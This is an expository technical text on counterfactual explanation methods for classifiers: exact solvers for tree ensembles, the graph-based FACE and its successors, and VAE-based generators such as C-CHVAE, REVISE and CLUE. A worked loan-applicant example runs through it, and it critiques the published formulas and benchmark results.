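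The thresholds in a tree ensemble divide the space of possible applicants into a finite number of boxes, and everyone in the same box gets the same score, which makes exact search possible. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) formulates the search for the nearest suitable box as a mixed-integer program called OCEAN. Where earlier exact programs used a yes/no variable for every leaf, OCEAN uses one for each level of a tree, recording whether the counterfactual goes left or right there. A tree with 32 leaves on five levels therefore needs five such variables instead of 32. The program finds the optimum for random forests and boosted trees, and it can include fixed features, features that may change in only one direction, and rules such as "a degree implies a minimum age".

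On six of eight datasets, Feature Tweak's counterfactuals were between 1.4 and 31.7 times as far away as these optima, and it found none on the other two. MACE's were up to 1.2 times as far, despite its guarantee. The guarantee's tolerance was a thousandth of the full range, which is probably a large fraction of the distance when someone is very close to the boundary.

The optima were often implausible. Parmentier and Vidal checked them with an isolation forest, a set of random trees that separates unusual records from the rest after only a few splits. They set it to treat 10 per cent of the training data as outliers. On credit card data, none of the optimal counterfactuals passed. Requiring them to pass raised the average cost from 0.03 to 0.56. Parmentier and Vidal don't regard this as a trade-off, because an easy route to a misleading target doesn't help anyone. The share that fails depends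 on the set-up, though. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, 70 per cent of the optima on the same credit data passed a similar check.

### Newer exact solvers

All exact methods find equally close counterfactuals for the same problem, so recent work has focused mainly on speed. In 2025, Raevskaya and Lehtonen used MaxSAT, which separates conditions that must hold from conditions that the solver may break for a penalty. In their formulation, the counterfactual must be valid, but the solver may break conditions that keep features at their original values. The penalties are set so that their total equals the distance from the original input. The method covers forests in which each tree has one vote.

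*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* extends MaxSAT to trees that contribute numerical scores and introduces CPCF, a competing method based on constraint programming. For a numerical feature, CPCF records only which interval between thresholds the value falls in, and it rules out impossible combinations during the search. Across ten datasets, MaxSAT was the fastest for single-vote forests. CPCF was the fastest for score-averaging forests and boosted trees, where the votes are not simple yes/no statements. When stopped early, CPCF and OCEAN can return the best point found so far, with a bound on how much better the optimum could be.

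A bank with thousands of refused applicants can avoid solving a new problem for each one. Khouna and colleagues convert the forest once into an equivalent set of boxes, each labelled with a decision, and index the boxes that give the wanted decision. For each applicant, the generator finds the nearest indexed box and moves each feature just far enough to enter it. The answers are still exact, but the conversion is the bottleneck, and the method works only for classifiers whose decisions are constant within such boxes.

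### Proofs that cover more than one point

A proof of minimality applies to one point and assumes that everything else about the person stays the same. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, instead prove that a change works across a whole region. Their generator first looks for a minimal set of features to change by going through the features one by one and fixing each at its original value if the solver confirms that the others can still flip the decision. This also produces a point where changing the remaining features works. From that point, the generator goes through the unchanged features and frees each one that can take any value without undoing the new decision.

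In the loan example, suppose savings can't fall below −1. If the applicant raises income to 1.1, savings must stay fixed, because the bank would refuse the loan if they fell to −1. The explanation that raises income to 1.6 requires a bigger increase, but the bank then approves the loan whatever happens to savings. Ignatiev and colleagues similarly note that points near the boundary tend to require more features to stay fixed, and they offer an optional step that looks for a point with a larger margin.

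The method was compared with three others on 3,755 predictions made by boosted trees and small ReLU networks across 21 datasets. The table gives the share of valid answers and the average number of features changed.

| Method | Valid, boosted trees | Features changed | Valid, neural networks | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region proof | 100% | 2.0 | 100% | 2.1 |
| DiCE | 99.97% | 2.3 | 100% | 2.1 |
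| Growing Spheres | 100% | 3.5 | 98.3% | 9.8 |
| Wachter's method | 92.2% | 20.6 | 89.4% | 20.1 |

The comparison counts any difference from the original value as a change, however small, which probably explains much of the figure for Wachter's method. It also doesn't measure how far each feature moves. The region method doesn't use a distance, so it may return one very large change where another method would return two small ones.

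The regions can also be narrow. For boosted trees, the explanations had to hold about eight other features fixed on average. For neural networks they had to hold about 21 fixed, on datasets that average 27 features, so the applicant would usually have little more freedom than with an ordinary counterfactual.

Ignatiev and colleagues also tried to list every counterfactual that changes the fewest possible features. With the boosted trees, they finished within five minutes for 3,327 of the predictions. The median number of such counterfactuals per prediction was 19, and one prediction had 17,697.

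## Searching a graph of real examples: FACE

An exact solver finds the nearest approved point, but that point may not resemble any real applicant. FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations) avoids this by choosing its answer from the records of real people. It also searches for a chain of similar people leading from the refused applicant to an approved one, so the advice is a series of small steps.

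In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) criticized nearest counterfactuals for two reasons. First, they may describe a goal that nobody like the applicant has reached, as when an insurer advises a severely disabled person to do more sports. Someone who does reach such a point could be worse off if the classifier wrongly approves a loan they can't repay. Second, there may be no gradual way to reach the counterfactual. A low-skilled mortgage applicant told to double their salary probably has to gain skills first. Even a realistic counterfactual can have this problem if the people it resembles form a separate cluster, with nobody between them and the applicant.

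### Measuring a path by the data around it

FACE measures the length of a path γ by a line integral that takes account of the data density p:

length of γ = ∫ f(p(γ(t))) |γ′(t)| dt.

Here |γ′(t)| dt is the length of a tiny piece of the path, and f weights that length according to the density there. If f is constant, the integral is proportional to the path's ordinary length. Poyiadzi and colleagues used f(p) = −log p in their first experiments, so a stretch of path through a sparse region adds more to the integral than an equally long stretch through a dense one.

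There are infinitely many curves to choose from, so FACE searches a graph instead. Each record is a node, and an edge joins two records if they are at most ε apart. The weight of an edge approximates the integral by using the density at its midpoint:

wᵢⱼ = f(p((xᵢ + xⱼ)/2)) · ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

The length of a chain is the sum of its weights. FACE can estimate density in three ways. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve on every record and adds the curves up. The k-nearest-neighbour version joins each record to its k nearest neighbours and infers density from edge length, with shorter edges indicating higher density. The ε-graph version also infers density from edge length, but it joins all records within ε of each other.

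The bank then sets a minimum score and a minimum density, and every record that meets both is a candidate answer. It also supplies a *conditions function*, which is true if a person could move from one record to another. This removes, for example, edges between people of different sexes and edges from an older person to a younger one. The bank can store one general graph and remove further edges for an applicant who refuses to change jobs.

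Finally, Dijkstra's algorithm finds the path from the applicant to a candidate with the lowest total edge weight. It visits records in order of their total weight from the applicant, so the first candidate it reaches has the lowest total.

### FACE on five applicants

Suppose the bank's data contain these five people, and A is the refused applicant.

| Applicant | Income, savings | Score | Straight-line distance from A |
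|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.13 |
| D | 1.2, 1.2 | 0.83 | 1.70 |
| E | 1.1, 0 | 0.55 | 1.10 |

E is the nearest approved person, but E's closest neighbour, B, is 0.81 away, so with ε at 0.6 no path leads to E. The only edges are A–B, B–C and C–D. FACE therefore returns C by way of B, which means raising income and savings to 0.4 and then to 0.8. If the bank requires a score of 0.75, C no longer qualifies and FACE returns D instead. This raises the applicant's target income from £42,000 to £48,000 and also requires more savings.

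With ε at 1.2, a direct edge connects A to E. If the density is 0.4 along the cluster and 0.05 on the way to E, the path to C has a weight of 0.92 × 1.13, or about 1.04, and the edge to E has a weight of 3.00 × 1.10, or about 3.30. Going to E through B lowers the weight slightly, to 2.93, but that is still nearly three times the weight of the path to C. The density weighting therefore keeps the applicant out of the empty region even when ε allows an edge across it.

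The larger ε does make the path less useful. A and C are now close enough to be joined directly, and that edge has the same total weight as the route through B, so FACE may return a path with no intermediate step.

### Problems in the published formulas

Anyone who implements FACE from the paper should first check the condition for deleting edges, because the printed pseudocode is wrong. It deletes an edge if the edge is longer than ε *and* the conditions function is true. According to the text, true means that the move is feasible, so the code would delete long permitted edges and keep every forbidden one. It should delete an edge that is too long *or* not permitted. Reading "true" as "forbidden" doesn't fix the code, because it would then keep long permitted edges.

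The −log weighting can also produce negative weights. The pseudocode declares densities to lie between 0 and 1, but a density isn't a probability and can exceed 1. If income and the gap between income and savings follow bell curves, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.1, the density at the centre of the loan applicants is about 1.6 and the weight per unit of distance there is −0.47. Dijkstra's algorithm assumes that weights are never negative, because going back and forth along a negative edge would keep reducing a path's total weight. Dividing all densities by the largest one prevents negative weights, but it raises the weight per unit of distance by the same amount everywhere, which favours short paths more strongly over paths through dense regions.

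The problem is worse with the ε-graph formula, which replaces the density with εᵈ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, where d is the number of features. With two features and ε = 0.5, every edge shorter than 0.25 gets a negative weight.

FACE takes much of its mathematics from *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs* (Alamgir and von Luxburg, 2012), which estimates density as k / (N · η_d · ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ᵈ), where N is the number of records, d is the number of features and η_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. FACE's k-nearest-neighbour formula omits the exponent d, so with two features, doubling the distance halves the estimated density when it should cut it to a quarter. The proof that these graph paths converge to the true ones also requires a weighting function that increases with density. Poyiadzi and colleagues used −log p, which decreases with density, so the proof doesn't cover their setting.

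FACE is meant to favour paths through dense regions, so it needs the edge weights. Alamgir and von Luxburg proved that in a k-nearest-neighbour graph, choosing the path with the fewest steps, regardless of weight, favours sparse regions, because neighbours there are farther apart and each step covers more ground.

### How little the experiments test

Poyiadzi and colleagues tried FACE on 500 simulated points in three clouds, with a small neural network as the classifier. For each of the three weightings, they began with strict settings and relaxed them. With kernel density estimation, FACE found no path at an ε of 0.25, what they considered a good counterfactual at 0.5, and a bad one at a still larger ε. They based these judgements on the properties that FACE was designed to have. The choice of ε matters a great deal, and the right value depends on the data.

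They also applied FACE to two handwritten zeros from MNIST, a standard set of digit images, and asked for an eight. Each path passed through a series of other zeros before reaching an eight.

FACE's original evaluation used no records of real people and did not measure distance or plausibility, and nobody tried to follow a path it suggested. The CARLA benchmark later tested FACE on tabular data.

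### People the graph leaves out

FACE can only return an existing record, so it often recommends a larger change than necessary. The loan applicant could get approval just past (0.67, 0.67), but FACE recommends C, which is a fifth farther away. With twenty features, the closest suitable person will probably differ from the applicant in most of them, so the recommendation is rarely sparse. FACE also reveals one customer's exact figures to another, which a bank may not be allowed to do.

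FACE gives some people no advice. With ε at 0.6, E has no edges, and a refused applicant in a similarly empty region would have no path to follow. Raising ε connects more people but permits larger jumps. A k-nearest-neighbour graph gives everyone some neighbours, however distant, but it can still break into separate pieces. Alamgir and von Luxburg note that this happens when k is below the logarithm of the number of records, or about 9 for 10,000 records.

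*FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) uses these pieces to audit fairness. It picks a few counterfactuals to serve a whole group, such as all refused women, and measures how many the group needs and how far its members must move to reach them. People can only reach counterfactuals in their own piece of the graph, so a group spread over five pieces needs at least five. A minority group with scattered records could therefore look disadvantaged partly because the bank has little data about it, and an auditor would have to separate that from unfair treatment by the classifier.

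### Whether one person can follow the path

The chain from A to B to C links three people's records, but none of those people has moved along it. B's record shows that someone can have an income and savings of 0.4, but not that A can reach those values. Suppose A is a nurse and C is a doctor, but the bank doesn't record occupation. Each step looks small in the bank's two features, even though A would have to get a medical degree to follow the chain to C.

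In FACE's own mortgage example, the path can show that skills come before salary only if the data include someone with better skills but the same salary as the applicant. If skills and salary rise together in the data, every step raises both, and the applicant doesn't learn which to work on first.

Density measures how common a situation is, not how hard it is to reach. A path through young employees with steadily rising pay would be dense and count as short in FACE's graph, but it would be of little use to a 60-year-old with the same income. Like other dependence-based methods, FACE also can't separate causes from correlations. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found this weakness in the major generators that work with any classifier.

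Records that follow the same people over time would be better evidence because they show who actually moved from one state to another. Poyiadzi and colleagues left this comparison for future work.

Even a feasible plan can fail halfway if, say, the applicant loses their job. *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry* (Sokol, Small and Xuan, 2023) therefore compares paths by how many other options they leave open. Taking a full-time job may rule out going to university, even if either would eventually lead to a loan. One of the paper's measures is how far a person can move straight towards one counterfactual while still getting closer to another. In the loan example, the whole move from A to C also brings the applicant closer to D, but only the first 69 per cent brings them closer to E.

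Sokol and colleagues extended FACE's graph with one-way edges for changes that people can't undo. Such edges can remove every path. When they allowed digit images only to gain ink, no viable path remained, so they let images lose ink too but weighted losing ink 1.1 times as heavily as gaining it.

### LocalFACE: building only the part of the graph it needs

Small, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse*, wanted a version of FACE that doesn't need the whole dataset and doesn't abandon people in sparse regions. They also object that FACE only finds a path to a given counterfactual. That seems unfair, since FACE compares all the candidates that meet its thresholds. Their method, LocalFACE, has three stages:

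1. *Explore* looks at the applicant's nearest records and steps towards one that is close by and has a high score. It repeats this, partly keeping its earlier direction, until it reaches an approved point.
2. *Exploit* collects records that lie in the direction of that point and in dense regions. It joins two of them if the line between them is dense enough, no matter how long it is.
3. *Enhance* runs Dijkstra's algorithm on this small graph.

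In the second stage, LocalFACE replaces ε with a test that samples the density along the whole line between two points. FACE checks the density only at an edge's midpoint, so a long edge can cross an empty gap on either side of the midpoint. LocalFACE could join A to C directly, because the cluster fills the space between them, without also joining A to E.

Small and colleagues tested LocalFACE on a random forest that predicts whether intensive-care patients are ready for discharge. LocalFACE found a path for all 2,806 patients in the test set. The three paths they discuss in detail each used between 1.3 and 5.2 per cent of the training data.

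The paths were less restricted than they should be for real advice. A patient's age could change by about 25 years and the length of their stay by nearly 12 days, in either direction. One path shortened the time the patient had already spent in intensive care. It also took the patient off a ventilator and briefly put them back on it at the sixth step. Small and colleagues point out that this happens to patients, but a doctor wouldn't plan it. The path includes that step because the search passed through a region where other patients' records looked like that.

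(One of LocalFACE's two weightings multiplies an edge's length by its average density, and Fragkathoulas and colleagues print a similar formula. Taken literally, both make dense regions expensive. In the loan example, the direct edge to E would cost 0.055 and the one to C 0.45, so the applicant would go to E.)

### Planning a path without the records

The k-nearest-neighbour and ε-graph versions of FACE estimate density from the distances between records, and these estimates can be very inaccurate. In *Learning Distances from Data with Normalizing Flows and Score Matching*, Sorrenson, Behrend-Uriarte and colleagues (2024) compared paths from a similar graph with the true shortest paths. Even for a simple two-dimensional bell curve, the graph's paths approached the true ones extremely slowly as the sample grew. Edge weights computed from a normalizing flow trained to model the density worked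 much better.

They also found that when the data have many features, typical records lie far from the centre, in regions of much lower density, so the shortest path makes a sharp detour through the middle. A person following that path as advice would have to become more average in every respect before moving on to the goal. They weighted distance by 1/p, which rises faster in sparse regions than FACE's −log p, so FACE's detours should be milder.

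Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza (2025), in *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning*, use the records only to train a density model. Their method, DAACE, treats low-density regions as obstacles, as in robot path planning. Each path consists of a few straight lines whose corners can be anywhere. A genetic algorithm moves the corners and the endpoint to minimise the integral of −log p along the path, where p is the modelled density. The endpoint must meet thresholds for score and density. DAACE does not give users real records or need the memory to store a large graph. A variant, BayesACE, models the density with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, so that experts can inspect it.

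The comparison used 15 simulated datasets modelled on real ones, with 5,400 counterfactuals per method. Because the data were simulated, every path could be measured by the true density. DAACE's paths were significantly shorter than FACE's, even when FACE used the true density and DAACE had to learn it. One corner per path was usually enough. BayesACE's slight overall lead over FACE with a learned density wasn't statistically significant. BayesACE did better when the penalty for sparse regions was mild, and FACE when it was strong.

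FACE with ε-graph weights did worse than Wachter's method in almost all settings, even though Wachter's method ignores density. This fits Sorrenson and colleagues' finding that edge lengths are a poor substitute for a density model.

The comparison favours DAACE somewhat. FACE could use only 1,000 sampled records, and Valero-Leal and colleagues connected every pair of them instead of limiting the size of a step. DAACE could put its corners anywhere, so one would expect it to find somewhat shorter paths.

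Valero-Leal and colleagues then applied BayesACE to 3,142 US counties, looking for changes that would improve each county's environmental quality by two categories out of seven. For the most urban counties, the counterfactuals improved air, water, land and infrastructure but slightly lowered the sociodemographic index, which includes home values and ownership. The researchers read this as a warning that environmental policies could make housing problems worse. The data can't establish that, because they show only which conditions tend to occur together.

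## Searching the latent space of a generative model: C-CHVAE, REVISE and CLUE

FACE can only recommend existing records. C-CHVAE, REVISE and CLUE can produce new records that resemble real ones by searching the latent space of a variational autoencoder (VAE). They change the applicant's latent code, and the VAE decodes the new code into a full record.

### Why nearby codes give realistic records

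The encoder half of a VAE turns a record x into a bell curve over possible codes z. During training, the software draws a random code from that curve and the decoder half turns it back into a record. The software then adjusts both networks to increase

E[log p(x | z)] − KL[q(z | x) ‖ p(z)].

The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the record, averaged over the random draws. The second is a penalty that grows as the record's distribution q(z | x) moves away from a fixed reference distribution p(z), which usually has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

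Because of the random draws, the decoder has to rebuild nearly the same record from a patch of neighbouring codes, so a small step in the code rarely changes the record abruptly. Without the penalty, the encoder could still give each record its own tiny patch, with meaningless codes in between. The penalty pushes the patches together until they overlap, so a code close to the applicant's usually falls within the patches of similar people and decodes to something like their records. Training encourages this but doesn't guarantee it.

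In the loan example, the decoder g(z) = (z, z) gives income and savings the same value. The refused applicant's code is z = 0 and the first approval comes just above z = 0.67, so income and savings both have to rise.

### How C-CHVAE models and searches the data

C-CHVAE stands for Counterfactual Conditional Heterogeneous Variational Autoencoder. Pawelczyk and colleagues split each record into free features x_f and immutable features x_p, and the model learns the distribution of the free features given the immutable ones, p(x_f | x_p). It takes the immutable features as an extra input, and its decoder returns only the free ones. An ordinary VAE would also rebuild the immutable features, such as age, and resetting the age afterwards could leave a 22-year-old with 25 years of employment history.

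It also replaces the single reference curve with a mixture of L equally weighted curves:

c is equally likely to be any of 1, …, L, and z given c follows N(μ(c), I).

Here μ(c) is the centre of curve c, and I gives each curve the same standard spread. The mixture lets groups of people, such as salaried and self-employed applicants, occupy separate regions of the latent space, so the search covers similar people first.

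The model gives each free feature a probability distribution suited to its type. Real-valued features can use a normal distribution, positive amounts such as income a log-normal one, and counts such as the number of loans a Poisson distribution. A categorical feature has one probability for each category, and features with fixed limits can use distributions that stay within them. The model treats the free features as independent given the code, the mixture component and the immutable features. The code must therefore capture any relationship between free features, such as income and savings, that the mixture component and immutable features don't explain.

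After training, the search resembles Growing Spheres but takes place in the latent space:

1. Encode the applicant's record.
2. Draw random codes from a thin shell around the applicant's code.
3. Decode each one and attach the applicant's original immutable features.
4. Submit the results to the classifier. If it approves any, return the one whose code is closest to the applicant's.
5. Otherwise, move outwards to the next shell. Stop if the search leaves the range of codes found in the training data, and report that no counterfactual fits the data.

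With shells 0.25 wide, the search for the loan applicant finds no approved points in the first two shells. It finds some in the third, which runs from 0.5 to 0.75, and returns the one closest to 0.67.

(The printed pseudocode gives the shell's outer radius as the step size, when it should be the inner radius plus the step size. Taken literally, the shells would be empty from the third round on.)

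C-CHVAE needs only the classifier's decisions, so it works with tree ensembles and closed services if the bank has data to train the VAE. It also doesn't need a distance between records, which helps when features include occupations or other categories with no obvious spacing. But the latent distance it uses instead depends on the VAE's training, and a bank would find it harder to inspect than a list of penalties for changing each feature. Two VAEs trained on the same data could rank the same pair of counterfactuals differently.

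### Measuring whether a counterfactual is faithful to the data

Pawelczyk and colleagues judge C-CHVAE partly by two measures that Laugel and others proposed in 2019. A counterfactual that does well on both is *faithful*. The paper calls one of them "proximity", although it concerns closeness to approved people and not to the applicant. Let a₀ be the record closest to the counterfactual among people whom the classifier approved correctly. The measure is

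P(x′) = d(x′, a₀) / min d(a₀, a),

where the minimum runs over all other correctly approved records a. A low value is supposed to mean that the counterfactual isn't an outlier.

The formula wrongly rewards counterfactuals near an isolated record, when it should favour those near a record close to the rest of the data. An isolated a₀ makes the denominator larger and so lowers the score, and a lower score is better. Take the approved applicants from the FACE example, C at (0.8, 0.8), D at (1.2, 1.2) and E at (1.1, 0), and suppose that all three repaid their loans. The plausible counterfactual (0.67, 0.67) scores about 0.33, while the implausible (1.23, 0) scores 0.15 because its neighbour E is far from C and D.

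*Connectedness* is a yes/no measure of whether a chain of points leads from a counterfactual to a correctly approved record, with every step shorter than a chosen ε and every point receiving the same decision. The result depends on ε, so Pawelczyk and colleagues report results for a range of values.

### What the C-CHVAE experiments found

Pawelczyk and colleagues illustrated the purpose of C-CHVAE with 10,000 simulated points from three round clusters and a classifier that approves any point whose second feature exceeds 6. For rejected points in the lower-right cluster, Growing Spheres and the integer program of Ustun and colleagues simply increased the second feature, which put the counterfactuals in the upper-right corner, where there were no data. Most of C-CHVAE's counterfactuals fell inside the clusters.

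The researchers then compared the methods on two credit datasets. *Give Me Some Credit* records whether borrowers ran into financial distress within two years, and *HELOC* covers credit lines secured on people's homes. C-CHVAE had the best outlier and connectedness scores on both. On Give Me Some Credit, it beat the other methods on the outlier score by up to 20 percentage points.

C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were harder to act on than those of competing methods, as measured by how many percentiles each feature has to move within the population. On Give Me Some Credit, both the total and the maximum percentile shift were larger. On HELOC, the difference was mainly in the maximum shift.

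The strongest evidence for C-CHVAE comes from its comparison with Growing Spheres and the integer program, because all three methods explained the same kind of logistic regression. HCLS, which required a direction for every changeable feature, explained a support vector machine instead, so its poor scores aren't directly comparable. The HELOC experiment seems to have used only one mixture component, in which case it didn't test the mixture prior.

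### REVISE follows the gradient through the decoder

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, introduced REVISE, which applies Wachter's kind of search to the code. It minimises

ℓ(f(g(z)), 1) + λ c(x, g(z)) over z,

where ℓ penalises a score far from approval and c is the distance between the original record and the decoded one. The search starts at the applicant's code and takes gradient steps until the classifier's decision changes. Unlike C-CHVAE, REVISE measures distance in the original features and needs gradients from the classifier as well as the decoder.

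REVISE also needs a suitable λ. In the loan example, with summed absolute change as the distance and the usual logarithmic loss, the search crosses the boundary only if λ is below 0.75. At λ = 1, it stops at a score of 0.33 and the applicant is still refused. C-CHVAE has no such weight, because it keeps widening its search until the decision changes or it has no codes left to try.

Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on credit card clients whom a classifier expected to default. For one client, the integer program of Ustun and colleagues recommended raising the latest payment from 80 to 6,010 and changing marital status. REVISE, applied to a neural network, spread the change over many features. It recommended a highest bill of 1,549 over the past six months but a latest bill of 2,060, which is impossible because the latest bill falls within those six months and cannot exceed the highest. The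 VAE in this experiment belongs to the same family as C-CHVAE's and, like it, generates each feature separately from the latent code, which probably explains the contradiction.

Following patterns in the data can also produce harmful advice. Joshi and colleagues applied a causal version of REVISE to records of low-weight twins, to find changes that would switch the prediction from death to survival. One recommendation removed three of the mother's risk factors but added diabetes. The researchers didn't intend these results as practical advice.

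### CLUE looks for certainty, not approval

CLUE was designed for another question. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, wanted to explain why a classifier is uncertain about a case, so that a doctor, for instance, could check the features responsible. CLUE minimises

H(f(g(z))) + d(g(z), x) over z,

where H is the classifier's uncertainty and d is mainly the summed change in features. It works best with a Bayesian neural network, which averages over many plausible sets of weights and is therefore less certain in regions with little data.

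CLUE's objective does not favour approval. The loan applicant's score of 0.12 has an uncertainty (entropy) of 0.37, which would rise to a peak of 0.69 at the decision boundary. Reducing uncertainty from the applicant's latent code therefore leads to lower income and savings, where the bank would refuse the loan with even more confidence. An optional term in d keeps the prediction close to the original, which is the opposite of what recourse requires. CARLA includes CLUE among its recourse generators, but anyone using it for recourse has to check the decision separately.

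CLUE did well at its intended purpose in a small user study. Antorán and colleagues showed machine-learning graduate students an uncertain case next to a similar case about which the model was certain, and asked whether the model would be certain about a third. Participants were right 82 per cent of the time when CLUE had produced the certain case, and 62 per cent of the time both when other people had selected it and when it was chosen at random. A follow-up, *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021), presents a method that returns several explanations within a set distance of the original code.

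### Features that change before the search starts

All these methods return the decoder's output, and the decoder rarely rebuilds a record exactly. Suppose an applicant has average income and slightly above-average savings, at (0, 0.3). An encoder that averages the two features gives the code 0.15, which the decoder turns into (0.15, 0.15). This reconstruction adds £2,250 to the applicant's income and removes half of the extra savings before the search starts, and neither change is related to the bank's decision.

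Reconstruction error can reverse the advice. An applicant at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.475 and could get the loan with a raise of just over £750. The code for this applicant is 0.5, and the search again ends at (0.67, 0.67), so the applicant would be told to earn £3,500 less and save much more.

Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that this happens with real data too. REVISE changed a median of nine features per client, compared with two for the sparsest solution of Ustun and colleagues. When Joshi and colleagues increased λ from 0.00001 to 10, the average move in the latent space grew 70-fold, but the average distance between the original and recommended records stayed at about 3,607 and the median number of changes stayed at nine. If most of that distance was reconstruction error, giving it more weight in the search could do little to reduce it. Pawelczyk and colleagues also attribute the many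 features that REVISE and CLUE changed in the CARLA benchmark to imprecise reconstruction.

Reconstruction errors can be large. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) reports the mean squared error for five types of VAE. A standard VAE's error was 0.48 on the Adult income data, 0.25 on credit data and 0.30 on bank data. If the features were standardised, 0.48 is poor, because returning the average record for everyone would give an error of about 1. A β-VAE, which puts extra weight on the penalty term, reached 0.95 on Adult. Models with larger errors also responded less to changes in the latent code, so a generator using one would have to move further through the latent space to change the decision.

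Antorán and colleagues found the same problem in images of handwritten digits. When they used a small VAE, just encoding and decoding an unusual digit made the classifier much more certain about it, and CLUE's explanations then included unnecessary changes. Larger VAEs reduced these changes. For tabular data, CLUE also hides changes of less than 15 percentile points in continuous features. This makes explanations easier to read but risky to use for recourse, since the hidden changes may be part of the reason the classifier approved the record.

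### Gaps and dead ends in the latent space

A decoder produces an output for every code, including codes that correspond to no real applicant. Suppose the bank's applicants form two groups, one with codes below 0.3 and the other with codes above 1.2. The first approved code is still 0.67, in the gap between them. It passes C-CHVAE's range check because it lies between the smallest and largest training codes.

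In *CRUDS*, Downs, Chu and colleagues (2020) constructed examples in which gradient search fails even though the VAE has learned the data distribution correctly. In one, REVISE stopped in a gap like this as soon as the decision changed. In another, it crossed a nearby part of the decision boundary into a region with little data instead of heading for the main group of approved points. In a third, the data formed an arc, and the only route to approval first led away from the boundary. REVISE followed the gradient to the end of the arc and got stuck. C-CHVAE would be less likely to get stuck there because it samples in every direction.

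Their own generator, CRUDS, draws samples instead of following a path. It trains a VAE whose code has two parts, one that predicts the outcome and one that describes everything else about the person. CRUDS keeps the second part, replaces the first with new values typical of approved people, and decodes the results. It then discards any that break known rules, such as the rule that education level cannot fall, and uses a decision tree to summarise the rest as a short list of options.

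On credit card data, CRUDS satisfied six causal rules 100 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 69 per cent for REVISE. The filter may account for part of that lead. CRUDS learns from labelled records and doesn't need the classifier, so a bank should check each result with the classifier before using it. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid in the tests, except on simulated data with a hidden common cause, where some of the advice made no sense.

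### Categories that don't change

Gradient steps in the latent space work poorly with categorical features if the generator rounds their values too early. A step might change an applicant's employment columns from (1, 0, 0), meaning salaried, to (0.9, 0.1, 0), which rounding turns back into (1, 0, 0). The applicant stays salaried however many steps the search takes, while income changes a little with each step.

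Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues (2024) found this rounding in the CARLA versions of the methods they tested. Their generator, TABCF, uses a transformer-based VAE, which represents each feature separately and learns how the features relate. Its decoder sends exact categories to the classifier but uses the unrounded values to compute gradients, a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. The search penalises distance in both the original features and the latent space. TABCF also gives the penalty term in VAE training very little weight, which improves reconstruction but makes the latent space less orderly.

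Across five datasets, TABCF found valid counterfactuals for 99 per cent of people, C-CHVAE for 97 per cent and REVISE for 54 per cent. C-CHVAE changed every numerical feature for nearly everyone, whereas TABCF changed 83 per cent of them. Panagiotou and colleagues see this as a bias towards numerical features, but reconstruction error would have much the same effect, because a decoder almost never reproduces a number exactly. C-CHVAE also changed slightly more of the categorical features than TABCF, 29 per cent against 27, and made smaller numerical changes on all five datasets. The clearest evidence of bias comes from Adult, where REVISE and C-CHVAE relied heavily on capital gains and losses, while TABCF used numerical and categorical features about equally. TABCF doesn't yet support immutable features.

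The validity figures for REVISE and C-CHVAE vary widely between studies, even on the same data:

| Study | REVISE, Give Me Some Credit | C-CHVAE, Give Me Some Credit | REVISE, Adult | C-CHVAE, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues (CARLA) | 100% | Not tested | 100% | Not tested |
| Panagiotou and colleagues | 13% | 96% | 84% | 99% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 80% | 77% | 81% | 72% |

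The last row comes from *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025). All three studies used CARLA's code, but with different classifiers and data preparation, so a bank can't assume that a published figure will hold for its own classifier.

### The same advice for everyone

In the loan example, the applicants at (0, 0), (0, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.1) all received the same counterfactual. The decoder can only produce people whose income equals their savings, so the differences between these three are lost. Real VAEs have longer codes, but they also tend to lose unusual details and reconstruct people as more typical than they are.

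Zhang and colleagues measured this with a diversity score based on the distances between different people's counterfactuals. On one lending dataset, CRUDS scored 0.02, REVISE 0.18 and C-CHVAE 0.23. Wachter's method scored 0.76, although only 57 per cent of its counterfactuals were valid. CRUDS gave everyone nearly identical counterfactuals, yet it tied with C-CHVAE for the best score on one of the study's plausibility measures. Giving every applicant the same typical approved record would also score well on such a measure.

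Zhang and colleagues search for counterfactuals without using the decoder. Their method changes the features directly and uses the encoder only to check that the result has a typical latent code. Features that the search doesn't change therefore keep their exact values, and a simple mask can hold immutable ones fixed. On the same lending data, the method's diversity score was 0.41 and 99 per cent of its counterfactuals were valid.

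Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, treat leading different applicants to the same counterfactuals as an advantage. Their VAE learns several typical profiles for each of the classifier's decisions. Their generator, LAPACE, draws a straight line in the latent space from the applicant's code to each approved profile and decodes points along the way. Applicants can choose a point near their current profile or one closer to the typical profile, which is more likely to remain approved if the bank retrains its classifier. The paths end at the same profiles for everyone the bank refuses, so two nearly identical applicants are certain to get the same endpoints, which most generators can't guarantee. But only the earlier points on each path reflect an applicant's own circumstances.

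## Explicit density constraints and generators that answer in one pass

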